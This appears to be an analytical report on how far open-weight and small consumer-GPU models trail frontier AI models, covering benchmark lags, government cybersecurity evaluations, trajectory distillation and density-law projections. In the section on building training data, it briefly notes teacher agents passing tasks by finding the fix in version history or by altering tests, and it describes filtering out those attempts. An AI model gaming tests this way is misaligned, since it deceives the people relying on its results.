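Most published studies measure only the open-weight lag, and they seem to contradict one another. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months. The May analysis of 17 benchmarks found a clearer rise since a low in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the lag on cybersecurity tasks had shrunk.

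The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The first figure is an average over almost three years, and the second over five months. The gap in index points grew from about 7 to 8, but the 90 percent interval for the later gap runs from 7 to 11. The index's scale also changed between the two editions, so a point didn't represent the same difference in both. The distance from o3 to GPT-5 was almost 6 points in October and less than 3 in the May data.

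The 17-benchmark analysis has better evidence that the lag grew during 2025. Its public and private groups share no tests, yet both show the lag rising after R1. But R1 matched o1-preview unusually quickly, so the rise is measured from the lowest point of a noisy curve and looks larger than it would if measured from the average. The data also stop in May 2026, just before several strong open-weight releases.

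AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering. AISI gave every model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

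The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also about seven months older and was not the best model for this work even when it was new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

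A time-horizon study by Lyptus Research, based on 291 cybersecurity tasks, found that open models trailed the frontier by about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reports. This is within AISI's range. The frontier's time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million. At that doubling time, giving only one side the larger budget would change the lag by ten months.

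The US government's evaluators at CAISI also found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they had put about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity, the closest match was Opus 4.6, which was four months older. However, the two open-weight models score within about two points of each other on all seven software, science and mathematics tests in the assessment, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is slightly ahead on two. The two-month improvement therefore probably comes from cybersecurity or from differences in how CAISI calculated the lag.

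Epoch's latest cybersecurity study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag than CAISI's. It compares models on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has the highest score of any open-weight model, 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) list GPT-5.4 from March at 157 and GPT-5.5 from April at 162, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

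Epoch counted those six to seven months back from October, when it published the study, but GLM-5.3 had come out by 21 August. If GPT-5.5 was the first public model above 160, the lag was no more than four months when GLM-5.3 was released.

Here are the estimates in order of the open-weight model's release, with lags counted to that release.

| Open-weight model | Weights available | Lag on general measures, in months | Lag on cybersecurity, in months |
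|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 to 8.5 | 5 to more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 | no estimate |
| GLM-5.3 | by August 2026 | no estimate | 4 or less |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 | no estimate |

The general figures for Llama, R1 and the two Kimi models come from Raschka, who used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On that index, the record-setting open-weight models of late 2026 had shorter lags at release than R1 did.

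### Why the estimates disagree

The lag may well have grown for a year and then shrunk. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it grew from early 2025 to spring 2026, but most of the short lags are for models released from June 2026 onwards. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also describes summer 2026 as a breakout for open models.

The choice of test can matter even more, and a model's lag on cybersecurity is a poor guide to its lag on programming. Kimi K3 was three months behind on Raschka's general measure and scored a point above Claude Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments, put it well below the newest frontier models. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s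 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

The measured gap in programming also differs between public and private tests. In CAISI's private PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on how many hidden tests the new version passes. GPT-5.5 scores 78.0 percent on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scores 41.7, but on the public SWE-bench Verified they score 81.0 and 75.3. Converted to odds, GPT-5.5's score is 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench and 1.4 times on SWE-bench Verified. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

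Other evidence on long programming work suggests a short lag. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to early June. If all the older frontier models took the test, GLM-5.3 trailed by at most about two and a half months. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch's staff gave six models tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

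The studies define catching up differently, even on the same test. AISI and CAISI look for a closed model with similar results, while Raschka requires an equal or higher score. The looser 5 percent rule in Epoch AI's May study reduced its estimate by two months.

No fixed set of tests can cover the whole period well because, as Cloutier and colleagues argue, each benchmark suits only the models of a particular era.

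### How releases create false trends

Both the frontier and the best open-weight score rise in steps, so the lag can jump without any change in how fast models improve. The table below shows the open-weight lag at six neighbouring scores, calculated from Epoch's May 2026 data.

| Index score | First frontier model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 3.3 |
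| 146 | o3, 16 April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 Dec 2025 | 7.5 |
| 147 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| 148 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 Jan 2026 | 5.7 |
| 149 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |

The measured lag depends on which scores are compared. Between scores of 145 and 147, it appears to almost triple in six months. But Kimi K2.5 passed 147 and 148 on the same day, with a lag of 9.4 months at 147 and 5.7 months at 148. That difference is entirely the time between o3 reaching 147 and GPT-5 reaching 148. Score differences of a point or two are also uncertain, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for each of these models spans at least nine points.

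The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Raschka's count had reached 93 days. If the lag is L0 on the day of a release and the next release comes T months later, the average over the whole interval is

L0 + T/2

The recent record-setting small models came out in April, August and November 2026, three to four months apart. The lag grows between releases, so a lag of six months at each release would average almost eight months over time. Comparing a figure from just before one release with a figure from just after the next can make the lag appear to shrink by three months or more when it hasn't.

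### The size lag

Hardly anyone has studied the size lag, so we have to estimate it from individual crossings. The earliest begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Epoch's October 2025 data, Qwen2-72B had passed 122 index points by 7 June 2024, and Gemma 2 27B passed that score on 24 June. The open-weight lag was therefore almost 15 months and the size lag about half a month. If Meta's Llama 3 70B had already passed 122 in April 2024, the size lag would be just over two months, still a small part of the total lag.

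In January 2025 the size lag was almost zero. DeepSeek published its large R1 model and, at about the same time, a 32-billion-parameter version trained on R1's outputs, which became the first consumer-GPU model to reach 40 on the Artificial Analysis index. A year later the size lag was seven months. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came within a point and a half of OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index in July 2025, and the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came within a point of that large Qwen model in February 2026.

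Size probably explains much of this growth. In mid-2024, Qwen2-72B had less than three times as many parameters as Gemma 2 27B. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has about 106 times as many as Inkling 2 Mini. Large open-weight models have become too big for home computers, while the memory on NVIDIA's top gaming card has grown only from 24 to 32 GB. It has therefore become harder for a small model to match the best open-weight one.

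These findings rest on six crossings, three from general indices and three from agentic tests. Two of the six end with Qwen's small models of late February 2026, so the crossings cover only five separate dates. Two of the agentic crossings are on SWE-bench Verified and involve small Qwen models released two months apart. The six crossings are enough to show that the size lag grew after early 2025, but not whether it is still growing. The agentic values range from 2.2 to 4.5 months and follow no clear order.

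### Shrinking, steady or growing

The total lag has a longer record. The coding, terminal and desktop tables give 16 completed lags for consumer-GPU models, excluding DeepSWE, whose frontier dates are uncertain.

| Small models released | Number of lags | Average in months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 4 | 6.4 | 4.5 to 9.4 |
| February to April 2026 | 7 | 6.1 | 4.9 to about 9 |
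| August 2026 | 5 | 6.0 | 3.9 to 8.1 |

A straight line fitted to all 16 lags falls by 0.7 months a year, with a standard error of 0.9. That is consistent with a steady lag, but also with a fall of two months a year or a rise of one. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 16 lags come from only eight small models. All the lags from 2025 are on SWE-bench Verified, and all the small models from 2026 are Qwen's. Without Qwen's August release, the trend could be quite different.

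The lag shrank before this period. Small models solved about 7 percent of SWE-bench Verified in late 2024, and in METR's results, two Qwen models from that year were 15 and 18 months behind. Since then, the best evidence of a shrinking lag comes from desktop tasks, where the lag falls from 6.8 months at a score of 60 to less than four at 80. But Qwen3.8-27B crossed 70, 75 and 80 on the same day, so the falling figures reflect how quickly frontier models' scores rose and are little evidence of whether small models sped up.

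The best evidence that the lag is growing is the set of scores that frontier models have reached and small models have not. As of 5 December 2026, this gap had been open for at least 7.4 months at 50 percent on DeepSWE, ten months at 75 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and more than a year at 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Even if a small model closed one of these gaps the next day, its lag would exceed the six-month average. Inkling 2 Mini already added an above-average lag on DeepSWE in November, of about seven to nine and a half months.

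Developers have less reason to keep improving on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, though, now that evaluators have moved to newer tests. On the remaining benchmark, DeepSWE, the long gap began with a single large jump by GPT-5.5. The evidence still best fits a steady lag of about six months, but there is a fair chance that the next few small models will raise the average lag.

### Frontier models the public can't use

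All these lags are measured from public releases, but developers have working frontier models before they release them. The full time an ability takes to reach a gaming card is therefore the measured lag plus the delay before release. If that delay is constant, every measured lag is too short by the same amount and the trend is unchanged. If developers start holding models back for longer, the true lag can grow while the measured one stays the same.

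The delay before public release varies a lot from model to model. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon only 13 days before its public release, while OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. CAISI later measured it at 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If no other public model had scored above 40.7 by July, the public lag had not yet begun for scores between 41 and 57, although Mythos Preview had been able to reach them for about three months.

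Counting Mythos Preview barely changes the lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score of 160 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag's starting date moves by less than a month. GLM-5.3 did not reach Mythos Preview's score of 165. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that five months after the announcement, attackers have access to similarly capable models. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Their standard of similar capability is also looser than matching Mythos Preview's score.

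Unreleased frontier models affect only the open-weight lag. The size lag is calculated from two dates, both for models that anyone can download, so it doesn't change when a frontier developer delays releasing a model.

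## Training small models on the recorded work of stronger ones

Small models need only a few months to match large open-weight ones, and distillation is probably the main reason. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For agents, those outputs are trajectories, which are complete records of the stronger model searching files, running commands and fixing bugs. Distillation doesn't explain all of the catch-up, because somebody first has to build an open-weight model that rivals the frontier. Small models have also gained from reinforcement learning and longer pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

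### From bug report to training example

Trajectory distillation starts with thousands of tasks whose solutions a computer can check. Developers collect past repairs from public software projects, or deliberately break working code, and package each task with tests. A strong model then attempts each task, often several times, while the scaffold records its actions.

The next step is to filter the attempts. *SWE-smith* (2025) kept only those that solved the task, a method known as rejection sampling. Suppose a teacher model tries four tasks, four times each. The tasks range from a one-line fix like the Django username repair (A) to a large redesign (D).

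| Task | Attempts | Passed the tests | Passed by cheating | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter keeps six of the 16 attempts. Four of them come from the easiest task and none from the hardest, so the student gets the most practice on the task where it probably needs it least. The one success on task C doesn't count because the teacher found the correct repair in the project's version history. For *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) scanned every command for such lookups. They also discarded attempts that altered the tests, submitted no repair or reached the step limit.

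The student then learns to predict what the teacher wrote, one token at a time. For a trajectory of tokens x_1 to x_T, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ m_t log π_θ(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) / Σ m_t

π_θ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to token x_t after reading everything before it. Both sums run over the whole trajectory. The mask m_t is 1 for the teacher's reasoning and commands, and 0 for the task description and tool output. The student still reads the tool output but doesn't practise predicting it, since the tools will produce it in real use.

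If the student gives the three tokens of a command probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 1.03, and about three quarters of it comes from the last token. Raising that token's probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.50. The mask can also leave mistakes out of the loss. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set it to 0 for turns with badly formatted commands, so the model didn't learn to repeat them.

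### Letting the student act

A small model trained this way learns only from situations that the stronger model encountered. If it makes a mistake that the stronger model never makes, it has no example of what to do next, and over a long task it can drift further from the situations in its training data.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student do the acting. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, the student attempts a task, and the teacher then computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The penalty for a token is

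log π_θ(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) − log π_T(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

where π_T is the teacher's probability. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the penalty is 3.0. If they agree, it is zero. The average penalty over the student's own attempts is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two models would behave in the situations that the student gets into.

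In one of the lab's examples, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The wrong answer received none, because it followed predictably from what came before.

Like on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning has the model practise on its own attempts, but it usually gives one reward per attempt without identifying which step went wrong, so training takes a lot of computing time. Qwen compared the two methods on a model that had already learned from teacher examples and scored 55.0 percent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent with 17,920 hours of graphics-card time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent with 1,800 hours.

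Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter student, whose score rose from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 training steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70 percent with more teacher examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. Both experiments used mathematics problems, so the reduction in computation may differ for agents whose attempts run to a hundred steps. The method does seem well suited to such agents, because when a small model wrongly declares a task finished, the teacher can penalise the exact point where it should have checked its work.

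### What the coding experiments found

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 7 to 20.6 percent. Researchers have continued to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and their results show how much later training can add when pretraining stays fixed. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2 percent in April 2025 and needed only two to eight data-center cards for training.

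By early 2026 the score had passed 60 percent. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4 percent for a model trained on teacher trajectories and then with reinforcement learning. Ahmad and colleagues list 62.2 percent for the model in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), which learned from trajectories alone. Its teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model with fifteen times as many parameters. In most of the roughly 300,000 trajectories, the agent could read and edit code but not run it, which avoided the work of getting thousands of projects to run. The student then trained on 13,000 trajectories with working tests.

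The table compares three recipes by their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student itself | Qwen2.5-72B | 6,548 | about 11 | about 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 313,000 | about 7 | 62.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 207,489 | 50.0 | 60.2 |

The 55-point gain in the second row is the best evidence that distillation can produce a capable small agent, but part of that gain was easy to achieve. The model in the first row almost doubled its score by training on its own successes, with no stronger teacher. Its main problem had been badly formatted commands, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tendency to repeat commands was a similar weakness. OpenHands also changed between the early and late results.

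The last row is the most relevant to current models. Qwen had already trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B for agentic work, and training it on more than 200,000 additional trajectories raised its score by only about ten points. The retrained model reached 61.7 percent in the other scaffold that Ahmad and colleagues used. On SWE-bench Pro its score rose from 28.4 to 36.8, still far below the 53.5 that Qwen reports for Qwen3.6-27B on its corrected version of that test. Public trajectories help a model a great deal if it has had no agentic training, but add much less if its developer has already trained it for agentic work.

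### More data and stronger teachers

Gains from distillation tend to shrink as the dataset grows. In Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiments, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. The student model reached 60 percent with 400,000 problems, and the lab estimates that reaching 70 percent would take two million. At that rate, each doubling of the data adds a little over four points.

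Nobody has measured such a clean curve for coding agents, but the available comparisons also show small gains from more data of the same kind. Scale-SWE-Agent was trained on about 71,000 Python trajectories and scored 59.2 percent. Ahmad and colleagues trained the same student model on about 24,000 trajectories, and it scored 56.0 percent in the same scaffold.

Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Ahmad and colleagues more than quadrupled their data by going from Python trajectories to all nine languages in their collection. The student model's score rose by only one to three points on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but by 14 points on a version of the test with other programming languages.

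They also found that a student trained on all the trajectories beat one trained only on the successes by two to three points on SWE-bench Verified and about seven on the multilingual test. They count 65,244 successful trajectories, which is 31 percent of the total, although they give the rate as 40.6 percent. Adding the failures therefore tripled the data, so the gain may come from quantity rather than from anything special about failed attempts. Failures could still be useful, because many contain sensible work on hard tasks that rejection sampling would throw away.

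*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) instead recovers hard tasks by using the known repair to help the teacher build a good trajectory. Its full method added 8 percentage points, largely from tasks that the teacher would have failed without help. Using the same computation for four times as many ordinary attempts didn't close the gap, so for the hardest tasks, the quality of the examples can matter more than their number.

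A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. MiniMax-M2.5 scores 80.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3.5-122B scores 72.0, but students trained on Qwen's trajectories beat those trained on MiniMax's by 1.2 points in one scaffold and 4.3 in the other. The comparison is confounded because MiniMax's trajectories included written reasoning and Qwen's didn't. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that a student needs more training to learn to reason than to learn which actions to take. In mathematics, Thinking Machines Lab chose an 8-billion-parameter teacher over a 32-billion-parameter one because the smaller one did slightly better.

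Students also pick up habits specific to the scaffold they trained in. Moving a student to a scaffold it hadn't trained in lowered its score by about one to five points. This drop may be one reason small models score lower outside their developers' own setups, but it is too small to explain the 18.6-point gap between Qwen's and Red Hat AI's results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

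In April 2026, SWE-HERO brought Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 62.2 percent. The same month, Qwen released Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 77.2 percent with fewer parameters. The 15-point gap gives a rough idea of how far a 2024 base model trained on public trajectories falls behind. Qwen had newer pretraining, private data and its own reinforcement learning, and it could also distill from its larger models.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the amount of pretraining data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Recent models had trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for getting the most out of a fixed training budget. Training a small model for longer costs its developer more, but the model still fits on the same card. The figures don't measure how many points the extra data adds on agentic tests.

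Reinforcement learning has also produced clear gains. DeepReinforce trained Ornith-1.0 from existing Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models, according to ornith-ai's *Ornith-1.0-35B*. In each training step, the model writes a scaffold suited to the task, then attempts the task with it, and the result helps improve both. The newer Ornith-1.5 also proposes its own practice tasks, according to *Ornith-1*. The gain may be narrow, though, since Ornith-1.0's advantage on terminal tasks didn't carry over to DeepSWE.

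Much of the work is choosing tasks. A model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, because every attempt gets the same reward. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a recipe called SWE-MeM that kept only 2,194 tasks, chosen because some attempts at them succeeded and others failed. In an earlier stage, the student supplied its own coding actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provided only examples of how to manage memory. Such a recipe is partly distillation and partly practice, so a developer could reasonably describe it as either.

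The best like-for-like comparison favours training on a teacher's examples over reinforcement learning. Ahmad and colleagues list two models trained from Qwen3-32B and tested in OpenHands. DeepSWE-32B-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, used reinforcement learning and scored 42.2 percent. SWE-Lego used supervised training on example trajectories and scored 52.6 percent. However, SWE-Lego is about half a year newer, and its developers had better tasks to choose from.

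The largest recent gains from reinforcement learning come from models far too big for a gaming card. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The new model scored 81.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 72.7 for Moonshot's own coding version, and 42.3 on Cognition's FrontierCode, compared with 30.1 for Moonshot's.

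A developer can combine the two methods by improving a large model with reinforcement learning and then distilling it into a small one, which costs perhaps a tenth as much as repeating the reinforcement learning on the small model. Inkling 2 Mini seems to be an example. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the developer removed two thirds of the model's experts during training. Experts are the blocks of parameters that a mixture-of-experts model chooses among for each token. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide* lists 128 experts per layer in the finished model, which implies 384 before the cut.

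Removing that many experts damages a model. Thinking Machines Lab repaired the damage by training the smaller model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model, almost 150 times the 6.8 billion tokens that teacher models generated for Open-SWE-Traces. Most of those trillion tokens were probably not agent trajectories, but the total shows how much more training data a developer can get from a teacher model it owns.

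The lab's launch material doesn't identify the internal teacher. If it resembles Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that came out two weeks earlier, much of what the small model learned originally came from the teacher's reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that model was trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. On many of them, an AI grader judged both the model's approach and whether the code worked.

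*SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen's research on the same combination of pruning and distillation for mixture-of-experts models. The small version of DeepSeek's R1 briefly cut the size lag to almost zero, an early sign of how fast distillation can be.

A small model can come out soon after a larger one in the same family without matching its performance, though. Inkling 2 Small scores 72.1 percent on DeepSWE, and Inkling 2 Mini scores 48.2 percent. The size lag depends on how long small models take to close gaps like this one, and a two-week interval between releases is little evidence of how long that takes.

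### The dispute over copying rivals

A company can distill its own large model without anyone's permission, but training on the outputs of a competitor's closed model is politically disputed. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Alibaba's Qwen team made most of the small models that set records in 2026, so the accusation is directly relevant to how far small models trail the frontier.

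AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, gives the most detail about what Chinese developers have done. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in April 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

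A project from February 2026 is closer to agentic work. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o, then almost two years old, write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model on the plans. These documents show that the practice is common, but not that Qwen3.8-27B or any other record-setting small model learned its agentic skills from an American one, though companies may not publish everything they do.

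A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

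Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. Academic researchers use closed American models as teachers too. *SWE-Next* (2026) built its training set from 3,700 trajectories by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Cognition did with Kimi. NVIDIA used two Chinese models as the teachers for Open-SWE-Traces. An open licence makes a big legal difference to this kind of reuse. Willison points out that the models Ornith-1.0 is built on have Apache 2.0 licences, which appear to allow it.

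The official's claim is hard to test, because nobody has trained the same Chinese model with and without American outputs and published the difference. Two results suggest that copying can't be the whole explanation. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher on DeepSWE than Claude Fable 5.1, and a model that mostly imitates another would rarely outperform it. Inkling 2 Mini, which an American company distilled from its own model, scores level with Qwen3.8-27B on Artificial Analysis's general index. A company can therefore reach the current level of small models by distilling its own model, though Alibaba reached that level three months earlier.

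### What hidden reasoning and access limits would change

Many companies that sell closed models show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which can make copying harder. In Open-SWE-Traces, students that learned only from actions and short messages did at least as well as those that also learned from written reasoning, which suggests that hiding the reasoning slows copying less than one might expect. It may matter more on harder tasks, where the commands alone don't show why the teacher chose them.

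Looped models could eventually hide more of their reasoning, because they do some of it without writing it down. So far the effect is small. Without writing out any reasoning, Thinking Machines Lab's research model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it made one pass through its layers, and about 37 seconds when it made three.

Closed access already rules out the cheapest method, on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes. Companies that sell closed models generally don't provide those probabilities, so a rival can collect finished answers and trajectories but can't have the teacher grade the student's own attempts in the same detail. Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab can get this grading from their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can get it from an open-weight one.

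Query limits would have to be strict to stop trajectory distillation completely. SWE-Next used only 3,700 selected trajectories, a tiny share of a large AI company's traffic. But copying a wide range of skills takes far more trajectories, and large-scale collection is easier to detect. Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, works better than limiting queries because rivals can't query the model at all.

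These measures would mainly lengthen the open-weight lag. At 48 percent on DeepSWE, large open-weight models took 3.1 months to catch up with the frontier, and small models took another 3.8 months. If restrictions had doubled the 3.1 months, the total would have been ten months instead of about seven. Doubling is a generous assumption, since it attributes a large part of the open-weight developers' speed to copying.

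If no new American outputs reached the developers of small models, the size lag would hardly change, because a small model can learn from an open-weight teacher whose reasoning and token probabilities are available to everyone. Kimi K3, which scores 20 points higher than the best small model on DeepSWE, is already available as such a teacher, so small models could keep improving for some time.

Individuals can do some of this training at home. Unsloth reports that its software can fine-tune a 4-bit Inkling 2 Mini on a 24 GB card, using at most 21.1 GB of memory. But its published speed tests used examples of only 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. In one part of Open-SWE-Traces, the teacher wrote an average of about 18,000 tokens per trajectory, not counting tool output. Training on full agent trajectories still needs larger hardware than most people own, even though the finished model runs on a gaming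 card.

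## Projecting what consumer cards will run next

Models that run on gaming cards will probably match today's best DeepSWE score, 79.0 percent, between spring 2027 and mid-2028. This range comes from extrapolating the scores of small models. A better-known method assumes that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every few months, and uses that rate to calculate when a large model's abilities will fit on a card. It gives later dates, but small models have usually reached those abilities sooner than it predicted, often by many months.

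### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed capability density as a measure of how much a model can do for its size. If a model has N parameters and scores S on a set of tests, its density is

ρ = N̂(S) / N

where N̂(S), the effective size, is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score. A 9-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 27-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

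To estimate effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fitted the curve

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text of correct answers, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. An S-shaped curve then converts loss into a test score. Inverting both curves, with D fixed at one trillion tokens, converts any model's score into an effective size.

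They applied this to 29 open base models, meaning models that have had pretraining but no later fine-tuning. The highest density rose exponentially with time:

ln ρ_max = At + B

The growth rate A is about 0.007 per day, so density doubles roughly every 3.3 months. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral's release, with 35 percent of the parameters.

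The published version of the Densing Law paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University), it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It extrapolates to an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model. The rate also depends on the choice of tests and reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and it has changed before. On the exam-style test MMLU, density doubled about every 4.7 months before ChatGPT came out and about every three months afterwards. None of the five tests they used is agentic. Three cover general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and the two coding tests involve writing short functions.

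### From density to a date

If the best density doubles every d months, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score halves every d months. A level that takes N parameters today will take N / 2^(t/d) in t months. Setting this equal to n, the size that fits on the card, gives

t = d × log2(N / n)

With d at 3.5 months and n at 27 billion, matching a 400-billion-parameter model takes 3.9 halvings, or about 14 months. Matching a 2.4-trillion-parameter model takes 6.5 halvings, or about 23 months. Qwen released a model of that size in August 2026, so the rule predicts that a 27-billion-parameter model will match it in July 2028.

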